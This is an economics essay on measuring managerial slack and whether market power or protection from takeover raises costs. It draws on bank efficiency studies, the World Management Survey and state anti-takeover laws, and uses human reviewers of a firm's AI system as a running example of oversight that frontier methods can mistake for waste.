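DEA and SFA would often give a firm different scores even with perfect data. *Preface to Topics in Data Envelopment Analysis* explains that a statistical regression fits all the firms at once, whereas DEA solves a separate problem for each firm. DEA finds the most favourable comparison for every firm but makes no allowance for luck, so its scores can be higher or lower than SFA's.

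Even two versions of DEA can give the same firm different scores. If D is twice the size of each rival, it scores 0.67 under constant returns to scale and 1.00 under variable returns.

It therefore seems reasonable to trust a finding that a firm is among the least efficient in its industry only if several methods produce it, and to ignore small differences between scores. Frontier scores alone don't establish why a firm is inefficient. *Recent Advances in Causal Analysis of the Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) draws on work that combines frontiers with tools for finding causes, such as comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff. An analyst needs tools like these to attribute slack to market power, as the research on banks will show.

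### When oversight looks like waste

An analyst can mistake human oversight for slack even when all these checks come out well. The claims company from earlier spends $8 a claim on its AI system and $1 on reviewers. If the analyst measures output by the number of claims, a rival without reviewers sets the frontier at $8, and the company's cost is 12.5% higher entirely because of reviewers' wages. But if the reviewers prevent errors that would cost an average of $1.50 a claim, the rival's true cost is $9.50 a claim, compared with the company's $9.

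D may be in the same position. Suppose settling a claim is worth $10, but errors at A, B and C do an average of $4 of harm per claim, while D's extra reviewers cut this to $1. Each of D's claims is then worth $9 and each of its rivals' claims $6, so a claim settled by D counts as 1.5 units of quality-adjusted output if a rival's counts as 1. D's inputs per unit of output fall from (4, 6) to (2.67, 4), which is its target, and its score becomes 1. If the reviewers instead doubled the value of D's output, D would help set the frontier, and B's score would fall to 0.93 even though B had changed nothing.

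The result depends on whose losses count. If the firms bear only a quarter of the harm from errors and the claimants bear the rest, a claim is worth $9.75 to D and $9 to the others, and D scores only 0.72. D's owners could fairly say that much of its review reduces profit, even though the combined benefit to D and the claimants justifies the cost. If the frontier is built from company accounts, that review will show up as slack.

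Apparent overstaffing also turns up where one would not expect slack. Asmild, Bogetoft and Hougaard (2011), in *Rationalising Inefficiency*, used DEA on the branches of a large Canadian bank that had well-developed staffing models and faced strong competition. They still found considerable inefficiency in staffing, so they asked how to interpret it. One possibility is that the extra staff did something the data left out. *X-Efficiency and Technical Efficiency* takes measured inefficiency at face value because so many studies have found a lot of it. But if those studies all leave out the same kind of output, having many of them does not make the finding more reliable.

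The obvious fix, adding prevented errors as a separate output, can instead overstate D's efficiency. If D is the only firm that prevents any errors, no blend of the others can match it, and DEA will give it a score of 1 even if it employs a hundred times as many reviewers as it needs. Entering quality as a percentage, such as the share of correct decisions, is also a problem, because economists have long disputed how DEA should handle ratios. It is safer to use amounts and to limit how much a prevented error can be worth.

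An analyst can test whether the omission matters by checking whether low-scoring firms also have many reviewers and few complaints, reversed decisions or lawsuits. A better test is to have the same experts recheck a random sample of claims from every firm, without telling them which firm decided each one.

She can also work backwards from the score. For D to score 1, its reviewers must add $3 to the value of a claim that would otherwise be worth $6. If a serious error does $300 of harm, they must prevent one such error per 100 claims. If the recheck shows that they prevent only one per 200, they add $1.50 per claim and D's score rises to 0.83. About half of D's apparent slack would then be useful oversight, and the other half would still need explaining.

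## Testing whether market power raises costs, with banks as the case

A firm can have slack for reasons unrelated to its market position, such as a bad manager. To test whether market power adds to slack, economists need many firms that do the same work but face different amounts of competition, and they have mostly turned to banks. Berger and Hannan (1998), in *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry*, chose commercial banks because these banks sell very similar products in many separate markets, some far more concentrated than others. American banks also file standard accounts with regulators. Tsionas, Malikov and Kumbhakar (2018), in *An Internally Consistent Approach to the Estimation of Market Power*, used data on 17,148 American banks between 1984 and 2007.

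Bankers also had a reputation for the quiet life. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen recall the writer Michael Lewis's "3–6–3 club", whose members borrowed at 3%, lent at 6% and were on the golf course by 3 pm. American states lifted limits on opening branches and on entry by banks from other states at different times in the 1980s and 1990s, so researchers could compare banks before and after each change.

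### Berger and Hannan's test

In a 1994 working paper, Berger and Hannan studied banks that together held over two thirds of all American banking assets. They estimated each bank's cost efficiency, which is the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, and measured concentration in its local market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With shares in per cent, four equal banks give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single bank gives 10,000. After allowing for region, state regulation, size and corporate governance, Berger and Hannan found that banks in more concentrated markets were significantly less efficient.

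Maudos and Fernández de Guevara (2007), in *The cost of market power in banking*, summarise the reasons Berger and Hannan gave for expecting market power to raise costs. Managers may take things easy, pursue aims other than profit, or spend money defending their market power, and incompetent managers may keep their jobs even if they don't shirk. Only managers who pursue aims other than profit are likely to spend the surplus on human oversight, and the test can't measure how common they are.

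Berger and Hannan claim that the lost efficiency cost several times as much as the ordinary welfare loss from monopoly pricing, the triangle that Harberger had measured. The lost efficiency may still be small, because the triangle can be tiny, as in Leibenstein's calculation. If market power raises a price by 5% and cuts the quantity sold by 5%, the triangle is about 0.13% of sales, so extra costs of only 0.5% of sales would be four times as large.

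### Demsetz's rival explanation

In 1973, the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a market can become concentrated because its best firms have grown, since firms with low costs earn more and also win more customers. Economists such as Joe Bain had instead attributed the higher profits they saw in markets dominated by a few firms to collusion. If Demsetz's explanation, known as the efficient-structure hypothesis, is right, concentration and efficiency should rise together, whereas the quiet-life hypothesis predicts that efficiency falls as market power grows.

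A bank can gain market power because its costs are low, and then let those costs rise because it has market power. Suppose that most banks in a region spend $100 a year on each account. One well-run bank spends only $80, so it undercuts the others and wins most of its town. Its managers then relax, and its cost drifts up to $88. Someone comparing the banks would find that the one with the most market power also had the lowest costs, and might reject the quiet-life hypothesis, even though market power had raised that bank's costs by 10%. This 10% is the relevant figure for judging whether a dominant firm can keep its reviewers, because it is the difference between what the same firm would spend with and without strong rivals.

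Researchers can separate the two explanations by including efficiency when they explain profits. If Demsetz is right, concentration should explain little about profits once they account for each bank's efficiency. Berger and Hannan (1997), in *Using Efficiency Measures to Distinguish*, found more support for Bain's view than for Demsetz's, though no theory fitted the data fully. They also found support for the quiet life hypothesis.

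Another way is to find something that changes a bank's market power but has no other effect on its costs. Economists call this an instrument. Good instruments are hard to find. Old limits on branching, for example, protected banks from competition but may also have raised costs directly by keeping banks small.

### The opposite result in Europe

Maudos and Fernández de Guevara used 29,744 observations of banks in 15 European Union countries from 1993 to 2002. They left interest payments out of costs, because a bank with enough market power to pay depositors little would otherwise look well managed. Cost efficiency averaged about 86%.

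Maudos and Fernández de Guevara's results with the Herfindahl index are hard to interpret. Concentration in total assets had no significant effect on efficiency. When they entered loans and deposits separately, loan concentration was associated with higher efficiency and deposit concentration with lower efficiency. A country where a few banks make most of the loans will usually have concentrated deposits too, so the two effects would largely cancel out, and neither deserves much weight. They also had to measure concentration nationally. Germany had the lowest loan concentration in 2002, with an index of about 180, but a German village may still have had only one bank.

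Maudos and Fernández de Guevara preferred the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost, divided by price. In 2002, the average European loan earned 6.7% in interest. After the cost of funds and the running costs of lending, 2.1 percentage points were left, so the index was just under a third. Banks with higher Lerner indices were more efficient, so they rejected the quiet-life hypothesis. But the effect was tiny. Doubling the index for loans was associated with a 0.29% rise in efficiency, which would take the average bank from 86% to about 86.2%.

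This doesn't flatly contradict Berger and Hannan, because the two indices measure different things. In the European data they were almost uncorrelated, with correlations of −0.07 for loans and 0.07 for deposits. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara also compared each bank mainly with itself over time, so they would have missed a bank that was equally slack for all ten years.

They suggest several reasons why market power might go with lower costs. For example, a bank close to its borrowers may spend less on monitoring them. They also suggest that banks with little competition are under less pressure to serve customers well, and poor service costs less to provide. This second reason matters more for human oversight, because a bank that dismissed half its complaint handlers would also have lower costs and so look more efficient. Market power could therefore reduce spending on human checks while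 appearing to improve management.

### Why slack can hide market power

The usual Lerner index is biased if a bank has slack. Suppose that two banks provide the same services, each earns $150 million in revenue, and each could cover its work for $100 million. One does, but the other lets its costs rise to $120 million. For both, 1% more output raises cost by 0.9%, a figure called the scale elasticity. Marginal cost multiplied by output is then 0.9 times total cost, and the usual index gives

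lean bank: (150 − 0.9 × 100) / 150 = 0.40

slack bank: (150 − 0.9 × 120) / 150 = 0.28.

The banks have the same revenue and the same opportunities, but the slack bank appears to have less market power because it has spent part of its rent. A researcher comparing them would conclude that market power is associated with efficiency.

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life Under Deregulation?*, Koetter, Kolari and Spierdijk (2012) proposed an adjusted Lerner index that accounts for rents a bank could have earned but did not. As Tsionas and colleagues write it, the formula replaces actual cost with the cost estimated from the efficiency frontier, so both banks in the example would score 0.40. For American banks, the adjusted index was significantly higher than the usual one and rose over time.

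After using instruments to correct the bias, Koetter and colleagues still found that banks with more market power were more cost-efficient, contrary to the quiet-life hypothesis. But these banks also fell further short of the profit they could have made, as the hypothesis predicts. That pattern fits Hicks's monopolist, who stops a little short of the most profitable price and output. A British government *Literature review* cites the article as support for the quiet-life hypothesis, but only the profit result supports it.

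Even that result may not hold up. Restrepo-Tobón and Kumbhakar (2014), in *Enjoying the quiet life under deregulation?*, objected to the assumption in the profit calculations that a bank's profit doubles when all its input prices double. Economic theory gives no reason to expect this. When they dropped the assumption, they found that banks with more market power were more efficient at making profits.

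*Measuring banks' market power in the presence of economies of scale* points out that the Lerner index can also be positive when a firm earns no rent. If the scale elasticity is 0.87, a bank whose revenue just covers its costs has an index of 0.13. The problem is worse for firms with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, such as software companies.

### Estimating market power and slack together

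Tsionas and colleagues argue that the adjusted index still relies on contradictory assumptions. Researchers usually assume that inefficiency is unrelated to market power when they estimate a bank's efficient cost. They then use those estimates to test whether the two are related.

To avoid this, Tsionas and colleagues estimated both at once, with the same data that Koetter and colleagues had used. Write C for a bank's cost, R for its revenue and L for its Lerner index. The two equations are:

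ln C = ln(frontier cost) + u₁ + v₁

ln(R/C) = ln(scale elasticity) + u₂ + v₂.

Here u₁ is inefficiency, v₁ and v₂ are noise, and u₂ = −ln(1 − L), which rises with market power. The second equation follows from the definition of the Lerner index. For the lean bank above, R/C is 150/100 = 1.5, which equals 0.9/(1 − 0.40). Tsionas and colleagues then use the data to determine whether u₁ and u₂ rise together.

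Banks with more market power were less efficient in all three versions of the model, as the quiet-life hypothesis predicts. When Tsionas and colleagues applied the older two-step method to the same banks, they found the opposite. The new result is more convincing because slack raises C and lowers R/C, which by itself would make slack banks look less powerful. The bias described above therefore works against their finding.

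The estimates imply that if a bank's Lerner index rose from 0.25 to 0.40, a large change, its costs would rise by at most about 4% in the version of the model where market power affects inefficiency directly (a coefficient of 0.166), and by at most about 12% in the version that fitted the data best. These are upper limits because inefficiency cannot fall below zero, and the model shrinks the effect to allow for that.

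However, the best-fitting version does not show the direction of causation between market power and inefficiency. Market power may make managers careless, or a third factor may affect both. The estimates also depend on the assumed distributions of noise and inefficiency, a weakness of all stochastic frontier models.

The evidence from deregulation is also inconclusive. In the best-fitting version of the model, inefficiency fell after states admitted banks from other states, but rose after they relaxed limits on branching and after a 1994 federal law opened interstate banking nationwide. Market power rose after all three changes. Deregulation let banks merge as well as compete, so researchers cannot simply assume that competition increased when it took effect.

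### Sign and size

Results from other countries are mixed too. Tsionas and colleagues cite studies that linked market power to lower efficiency among German savings banks and among banks in China and other developing countries, but also several European studies that found the opposite. Eggoh found that market power reduced cost efficiency at 63 banks in seven West African countries from 2004 to 2016. In *The efficiency cost of market power in banking*, Al-Jarrah and Gharaibeh (2009) repeated Berger and Hannan's test on Jordanian banks from 2001 to 2005. They found no significant effect and rejected the quiet-life hypothesis. Rejecting it goes too far, since five years of data from one small country could easily miss a real effect.

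Whether market power raises or lowers banks' costs therefore remains uncertain. The joint estimates give some reason to favour the quiet life hypothesis, but one good study that doesn't establish the direction of causation can't outweigh all the contrary results.

The size of the effect on costs is easier to assess, provided one ignores comparisons with the welfare triangle. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara calculated that reducing market power to the European average in the countries above it would have brought a welfare gain of 0.32% of GDP in 2002, while the extra inefficiency would have cost only 0.0014%. Berger and Hannan had found the cost effect to be several times the triangle. Much of this contrast may come from how each pair measured the triangle. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara set it at half of what banks earned above marginal cost, which is correct for a monopolist with a straight-line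 demand curve but too high for banks with rivals. By that method, the 5% overcharge in the earlier example would produce a triangle of 2.4% of sales instead of 0.13%. Extra costs of 0.5% of sales would then be about a fifth of the triangle instead of four times its size.

Direct estimates of cost suggest that market power explains only part of banks' slack. In the best-fitting model of Tsionas and colleagues, the average American bank's costs were about 22% above the frontier, and even a large rise in market power would add at most 12%. In the European estimates, the effect is far smaller and goes the other way, with market power lowering costs. An analyst therefore can't assume that a dominant firm has much slack, or that more competition would eliminate a firm's slack.

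These figures come from banks with moderate market power, whose Lerner indices average roughly a third. A firm with much larger rents could afford far more slack than these averages suggest, but the bank studies can't show whether its managers would allow it.

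## Comparing management quality across more and less competitive markets

The World Management Survey, which began in 2004, provides direct evidence of what managers do, which a bank's spending figures don't show. Interviewers telephone factory managers, ask how they run their factories, and score the answers. If weak competition makes managers slack, firms with few rivals should score worse.

### How the survey works

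The interviewers score 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), covering how a firm organises production, monitors performance, sets targets, and rewards, promotes or dismisses people. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) reports the first round, which covered 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The scoring grid came from a consulting firm, but Bloom and Van Reenen took no money from the consultancy and left its clients out of the sample.

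The interviews are double-blind. Managers don't know that anyone is scoring them, and interviewers don't know how well the firm is doing. Managers can guess the right answer to a question like "Do you promote people on merit?", so interviewers ask open questions, such as how the firm promotes people, and press for recent examples until they can settle on a score.

One of the practices is how a firm deals with problems in production. An American firm that scored 1 had no way of recording problems or improving the process. Another American firm, which scored 3, had a box for anonymous suggestions, and staff reviewed them weekly. At a German firm that scored 5, employees filmed the critical steps and entered every problem in a database, and a manager had to review and sign off each one. Another practice is tracking performance. At a firm that scored 1, the manager had last asked for reports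 about eight months earlier, and he had them printed for just a week, until output recovered.

Interviewers averaged more than 50 interviews each, so Bloom and Van Reenen could correct for harsh and lenient scorers. They also corrected for the time of the interview, because scores were highest for senior managers on Friday mornings and lowest for junior managers on Monday afternoons. To test reliability, they had a second interviewer call a different manager at 64 of the firms, usually at another plant. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) reports a correlation of only 0.51 from the same check at 222 firms in a much larger sample. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between plants, but one interview is still too unreliable to judge one dominant firm by, and the survey is more useful for comparing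 large groups of firms.

### Scores, productivity and the number of rivals

Bloom and Van Reenen compared the scores with company accounts, because a low score would be poor evidence of slack if it only meant that a firm ignored consultants' fashions. Firms three quarters of the way up the ranking were 3.2% to 7.5% more productive than firms a quarter of the way up, depending on what else the comparison took into account. High scorers were also more profitable and less likely to go bankrupt in the following year, though only eight firms did. Good management might not have caused these differences, but Bloom and colleagues cite an experiment with Indian textile firms in which raising the score by one standard deviation raised productivity by 10%.

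Bloom and Van Reenen used three measures of competition: imports relative to domestic production, the average profit margin of other firms in the same industry and country (a low margin suggests strong competition), and the number of competitors managers reported. By every measure, firms facing more competition had significantly higher management scores.

The difference was modest. Bloom and Van Reenen rescaled the score for each practice to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaged the scores. Firms with five or more competitors averaged 0.14 higher than firms with fewer, after allowing for industry, country, size and other differences. Based on the productivity figures above, a gap of that size would go with about 0.5% to 1% higher productivity. The gap is also about a fifth of the standard deviation of firms' average scores, so the Indian result would imply about 2%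 higher productivity. Either figure is small next to the average American bank's excess cost of 22%. Adding rivals would probably remove only a small part of an ordinary firm's slack, at least through these practices.

The effect is easier to see among the worst-run firms. In the whole sample, 7% of firms scored 2 or less, compared with 4.2% of firms with five or more competitors.

These comparisons don't prove that competition improves management. Bloom and Van Reenen argue that the comparisons probably understate competition's effect, because a well-run firm earns high profits and outgrows its rivals, which makes its market look less competitive. But comparisons that use managers' own counts of their competitors could overstate the effect, since an alert manager may know of more competitors.

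It is also unclear what managers with few rivals were doing instead, since they did not work significantly shorter hours. A high score requires unpleasant work, such as confronting people who perform badly. Managers can avoid that work without cutting their hours, and Hicks's "quiet life" may consist largely of doing so.

Who ran the firm could matter more than the number of rivals. Family firms whose chief executive had got the job as the eldest son scored 0.32 lower than other firms, more than twice the difference between few and many competitors. About one firm in seven in France and Britain had such a chief executive, but only 3% in Germany and the United States. Family ownership alone made no significant difference. An eldest son who has always known he would get the job may have little reason to prepare for it, and the family passes over everyone else who could do it. The family may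 accept lower profits because it enjoys running a business that bears its name. The same attachment could lead it to keep a costly practice it believes in.

### Better management or bigger market shares

Competition can raise an industry's average management score even if no firm changes how it is managed. Suppose two firms of equal size score 4 and 2, so the average is 3. If the better-managed firm grows until it employs three quarters of the workers, the average weighted by employment rises to 3.5.

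Bloom and colleagues use this distinction to analyse 11,383 firms in 34 countries, with interviews from 2004 to 2014. Write Mᵢ for a firm's score, sᵢ for its share of employment, and M̄ and s̄ for their plain averages. Then

weighted average = M̄ + Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)(sᵢ − s̄).

In the example, the sum is 1 × 0.25 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 0.5. The United States had the highest weighted average, 0.90 standard deviations above the mean for the whole sample. The unweighted average accounted for 0.50 of this, and the tendency of better-managed firms to be bigger accounted for the other 0.40.

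To see how competition affects each part, Bloom and colleagues followed industries within countries over time, once counting every firm equally and once weighting firms by size. The table shows how many standard deviations the average management score changed when each measure of competition rose by one standard deviation.

| Measure of competition | Every firm counts equally | Firms weighted by size |
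|---|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Imports from all countries | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Imports from China | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gap between the columns is the part due to better-managed firms having larger shares. It is nearly half of the total for profit margins and zero for Chinese imports. Chinese imports are the better test because they rose mainly after changes in trade policy, not because domestic firms had become badly managed. But the figures are too imprecise to be conclusive. When Bloom and colleagues redrew their sample 500 times, weighting by size gave a larger effect in 84% of the draws for profit margins but only 52% for Chinese imports.

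The plain average of management quality isn't a clean measure of improvement either, because it rises both when managers do better and when badly run firms close. In Bloom and colleagues' theoretical model, it rises because badly run firms close. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same firms as competition changed.

If competition makes managers rethink their habits, a new rival could soon lead the claims company to drop its reviewers. If it instead works by shifting market share, the company may keep its reviewers and its bad habits while customers leave, and human review would decline only as the company lost contracts. That decline could be slow in a protected market. An American firm that is one standard deviation better managed than another has about 268 more employees on average, while in southern Europe the difference is only about 69. High tariffs also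 weaken the link between good management and firm size.

### Differences inside one firm

The US Census Bureau ran a written version of the survey in 2010, with 16 questions on monitoring, targets and incentives. Factories had to answer by law, and *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2016, draft) analyses replies from over 30,000 of them. The bureau mistakenly sent reminders to some factories that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a second person filled in the form. The two sets of answers differed enough to imply that about 45% of the variation in scores between factories was measurement error.

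About half of the remaining variation was between factories that belonged to the same firm. This share rose from about a tenth in firms with three factories to about two thirds in firms with 500. A large AI firm could therefore have careful reviewers in one office and careless ones in another, and an analyst who interviewed only one manager would miss this.

The draft also contains evidence that competition improves management, particularly at the worst-run factories. This evidence comes from profit margins and from exchange rate movements that exposed some industries to more foreign competition than others. But competition, state business laws, the arrival of large new factories nearby and access to college graduates together explained only about a third of the variation in management.

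### English hospitals in marginal constituencies

The strongest evidence that competition causes better management comes from hospitals. In England, the central government controls which public hospitals open and close. Closing one can lose the governing party votes, so the government has a reason to avoid closures in marginal constituencies, where the party expects a close election. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2013) used this incentive in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* to test whether competition improves management.

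They use political margins as their instrument, the kind of instrument that researchers looked for in the bank studies. A hospital in a politically marginal area has more rivals for reasons unrelated to how well it is managed. In the published version, *The impact of competition on management quality* (2015), one more rival raised management quality by 0.4 standard deviations and survival rates from emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. The effect on management is about twice the difference between manufacturers with few competitors and those with many, which fits Bloom and Van Reenen's suspicion that simple comparisons understate the effect of competition.

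The method would fail if governments also favoured marginal areas in other ways that improve management, such as by sending them extra money or better managers. Closures might also change the capacity of the hospitals that remain. The results held up in checks for both problems, although no check can rule out every hidden favour.

Patients pay nothing for treatment at these hospitals, so the hospitals have to attract them with benefits such as better care or shorter waits. The claims company's rivals can win over insurers by dropping reviewers and charging less, and the hospital study gives no reason to expect this kind of competition to improve checking. The study is more relevant to an AI firm whose customers suffer from its mistakes and can tell which supplier makes fewer.

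### Whether a high score means more human checking

The 18 practices don't include human oversight of AI, so a firm could score highly with a lot of human checking or very little.

The German firm whose managers signed off every problem did a lot of checking and scored high on recording and fixing production problems. Of the 18 practices, this one had the strongest link with productivity. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 4.4% higher productivity, though several other practices came close enough that the ranking may be due to chance. If good checking causes the gain, it pays for itself. Similarly, a health-care paper listed on the survey's website alongside *Healthy Business?* found that hospitals whose boards paid more attention to clinical quality had managers who monitored it better.

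However, firms earn top marks when employees solve problems in the ordinary course of work, without special teams or extraordinary effort. A separate department of reviewers might count against a firm. Firms earn the same marks for tracking performance whether people or software do it. One question in the Census survey was how often a factory tracked its performance, with answers from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". Software can do this tracking more cheaply than a supervisor can.

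Good managers are also more likely to notice when oversight costs more than it saves. If the claims company's reviewers come to save only 15 cents a claim, a manager who tracks results closely will soon find out, while one who asks for reports every eight months may not. If competition improves management, it could therefore strengthen the checks that save the firm money and put at risk those that mostly protect claimants.

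Good management practices fade if nobody maintains them. Bloom and colleagues estimate that a firm's investment in management loses about 13% of its value a year, which would halve it in five years. In an eight-year follow-up to the Indian experiment, practices declined mainly because plant managers had left. Oversight at a dominant firm could likewise depend on a few people who care about it.

To find out how management scores relate to oversight, interviewers could also ask what share of the AI system's decisions a person checks before they take effect, how long a check takes, and what happened the last time a reviewer overruled the system. Researchers could then compare the answers with the 18 scores and with the number of rivals each firm has. They should count overruled decisions as well as reviewers, and recheck a sample of the approved ones. If firms with few rivals employ more reviewers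 who catch fewer errors, headcount alone would make their oversight look better than it is.

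## Testing whether managers protected from takeover let costs rise

A firm that spends more than it needs to is at risk from takeover as well as from strong rivals. If its managers let costs rise, the share price falls, and an outsider can buy control, replace the managers and keep the savings. Economists call this outsider a raider, and the takeover hostile if the company's board opposes it. A raider who bought the claims company could dismiss its reviewers and earn an extra $1 a claim. Market power therefore protects the reviewers' jobs only if the company's managers are also safe from raiders, or if its owners want to keep the reviewers too.

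In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) study what managers do when a takeover becomes less likely. Managers of large American companies usually own only a small share of the company. In one sample, 90% of chief executives held less than 5% of the shares, so most of the money they might waste belonged to other people.

### Thirty state laws

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed business combination laws. These laws stop a raider who buys a large stake in a company from merging with it or selling its assets for three to five years, unless the board gave its approval before the raider bought the stake. Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed the purchase price and repaid the loan by selling parts of the company, so the delay made hostile takeovers harder to finance.

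Each law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are. Suppose two factories are in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. Delaware passed its law in 1988 and California passed none. A recession in New York would affect both factories, but only the Delaware company's managers gained protection. If wages then rose by 5% at its factory and 4% at the other, the estimated effect of the law would be 1 percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in affected firms with the change in unaffected firms over the same period.

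The method works only if the laws did not result from changes already under way in the firms they covered. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that a single company facing a takeover often pushed for the law. Arizona's was called the "Greyhound Bill" because Greyhound executives had practically written it. Its passage had little to do with the prospects of most other companies incorporated in Arizona.

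### Higher wages and fewer hard decisions

Bertrand and Mullainathan matched census records of factories with company accounts for 1976 to 1995, which gave them about 224,000 yearly observations. They used separate census data for head offices and other support offices.

| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | Up 1.3% |
| White-collar wages in offices | Up about 4% |
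| Chance that the firm closes or sells a given plant in a year | Down 2.5 points, from an average of about 9% |
| Chance that a plant is newly built or bought in a year | Down 1.9 points, from an average of about 6.5% |
| Investment in existing plants | No significant change |
| Productivity rank within the industry | Down 1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital | Down 0.8 points, from an average of about 21% |

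Protected managers opened or bought fewer plants, and their firms did not grow significantly. Many economists had expected managers with a free hand to build empires by adding more plants than shareholders would want. But closing a plant means laying people off and facing their union, while opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting managers elsewhere in the firm. Managers who wanted a quiet life would avoid both, and might pay higher wages to keep the peace. The main sign of empire building was a rise in office staff of roughly 9% to 12%, although this estimate is imprecise.

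Productivity was lowest two years or more after the law. If higher wages had been a good investment because they made workers more committed, it should eventually have risen. Productivity also fell when Bertrand and Mullainathan measured labour in hours instead of wages, so higher pay alone can't explain the decline.

If these results are right, a protected manager would probably keep the claims company's existing reviewers, because dismissing them would be unpleasant. But the manager might never get round to setting up a review team for a new AI system. The growth in office staff is more encouraging, since reviewers work in offices, but the data don't show what the extra staff did.

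Some of the results are fragile. When Bertrand and Mullainathan compared only firms in states that eventually passed a law, the rise in production wages shrank to 0.6% and was no longer significant. The fall in return on capital almost disappeared once they allowed large and small plants to follow different trends. In the year before a law passed, the firms it would cover were opening or buying plants at a rate 1.7 points higher than expected. A difference that large before the law took effect suggests something else was happening in those firms.

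### Where competition was weak

Armen Alchian, Milton Friedman and George Stigler argued in the 1950s that managerial slack cannot survive in competitive industries, because firms that have it are driven out of business. If so, protection from takeover should raise costs only where competition is weak. *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010) tested this prediction using the same 30 laws.

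They measured performance by return on assets, which is operating income before depreciation divided by total assets. It fell by 0.6 percentage points on average after a law passed. To see how the fall varied with competition, they used the Herfindahl index with market shares written as fractions, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The main estimate in Giroud and Mueller's 2007 draft is

change in return on assets = 0.001 − 0.033 × Herfindahl index.

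The formula gives a fall of 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth of industries, where the index averages 0.067, and 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth, where it averages 0.479. Giroud and Mueller's 2009 summary of the forthcoming article has the same figures.

The two figures come from a straight line fitted to all the industries. When Giroud and Mueller divided the industries into three groups, return on assets fell by 0.8 percentage points in the middle group and 1.2 in the most concentrated, and did not change significantly in the most competitive. The main difference was therefore between highly competitive industries and the rest. Protection from takeover may affect a firm's costs even when the firm is not close to being a monopoly.

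Overhead, wages and the cost of inputs rose after the laws, but only in the less competitive industries. The wage result is weak because few companies reported their wage bills. Investors seem to have expected this pattern. Around the first newspaper reports of a law, share prices fell by 0.54% for firms in more concentrated industries and did not change significantly for the others. But Giroud and Mueller could find such reports for only 19 of the 30 laws.

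Even the larger effect would not pay for much oversight. For a firm whose yearly revenue equals its assets, 1.5 points of return on assets is 1.5% of revenue, less than a third of the 5% that the programme considered earlier cost. The firms were also already spending that money on other things.

In their 2007 draft, Giroud and Mueller described their results as the first direct evidence for the claim by Alchian, Friedman and Stigler. In the abstract of their 2008 draft, they said only that the results fit the idea that competition reduces slack. The milder claim is the right one, because studying the laws' effects can reveal only slack that the added protection created. A competitive firm that wasted 10% of its costs both before and after the law would show no effect.

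### The poison pill

Lawyers were puzzled that economists found any effects from business combination laws. Catan and Kahan (2014) argue in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2016, that these laws added almost nothing to a defence most companies already had.

That defence is the poison pill, a plan that lets every shareholder except the raider buy new shares at a discount once the raider's stake passes a set limit. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and a raider buys 20 of them. The pill lets the owners of the other 80 shares buy two new shares at $5 each for every share they own. If they all do so, the company has 260 shares and $800 more in cash, so each share is worth $6.92. The raider's shares have lost about 31% of their value, and its stake has shrunk from 20% to less than 8%.

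A board can adopt a poison pill at short notice without asking shareholders, so even a company without one is protected if its state allows pills. Catan and Kahan write that no raider had acquired a company while a pill of this kind was in force. Courts in Delaware, where about half of public companies are incorporated, upheld pills in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law.

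The laws could have mattered more in states where the validity of pills was in doubt. Between 1986 and 1989, court decisions under the laws of six states, including New York and New Jersey, held or strongly suggested that such pills were invalid. But Catan and Kahan found that in the few hostile bids for companies that were covered by a law and could not use a pill, the law did not stop the takeover. However, Bertrand and Mullainathan cite a study in which share prices fell by about 0.5% when business combination laws were announced, so investors apparently thought the laws would have some effect.

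Catan and Kahan also found errors in the dates given for laws and in the lists of companies those laws covered. For example, a common source of company data recorded only a company's latest state of incorporation, so if a company had changed states, researchers could apply the wrong state's law to its earlier years. In their published article, Catan and Kahan re-examined studies of managers' shareholdings, company debt and bond prices, and concluded that omitted variables or badly specified regressions explained the results. They did not rerun Bertrand and Mullainathan's tests or Giroud and Mueller's.

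By then economists had used the laws to study many subjects, including patents and managers' attitudes to risk. *Playing it Safe?*, a 2014 working paper by Todd Gormley and David Matsa, dealt with attitudes to risk. If the laws gave managers no extra protection, all of this work would be in doubt.

### Adding the legal context

Karpoff and Wittry took a middle position in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, which they published in final form under another title in 2018. They agreed that earlier studies had neglected companies' other defences, other takeover laws and important court decisions. But they argued that using a poison pill has drawbacks for managers, so a takeover law could still give them some additional protection.

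Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, reproduced earlier estimates of the effect of business combination laws on seven outcomes, with and without controls for the legal context. All seven effects were at least weakly significant without the controls, but only three remained so once they were added. The estimated fall in return on assets shrank from 1.7 percentage points to 0.8 and was no longer significant.

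Overhead is the outcome closest to spending on reviewers. Its estimated rise shrank from 1.8% of assets to 1.1% but remained significant. Overhead rose by a further 2.6% of assets after a federal appeals court upheld Wisconsin's law in 1989, as one would expect if managers trusted the laws more once their validity was clear. Karpoff and Wittry concluded that dismissing every earlier result as spurious would be unreasonable.

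### How staggered laws can mislead a regression

The standard regression in these studies is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δ × BCᵢₜ + eᵢₜ,

where y is the outcome for firm i in year t, such as its costs. The term α allows for permanent differences between firms, γ allows for changes that affect every firm in a given year, and e is noise. BC is 1 if a law covers the firm and 0 if not, so δ should be the effect of the law.

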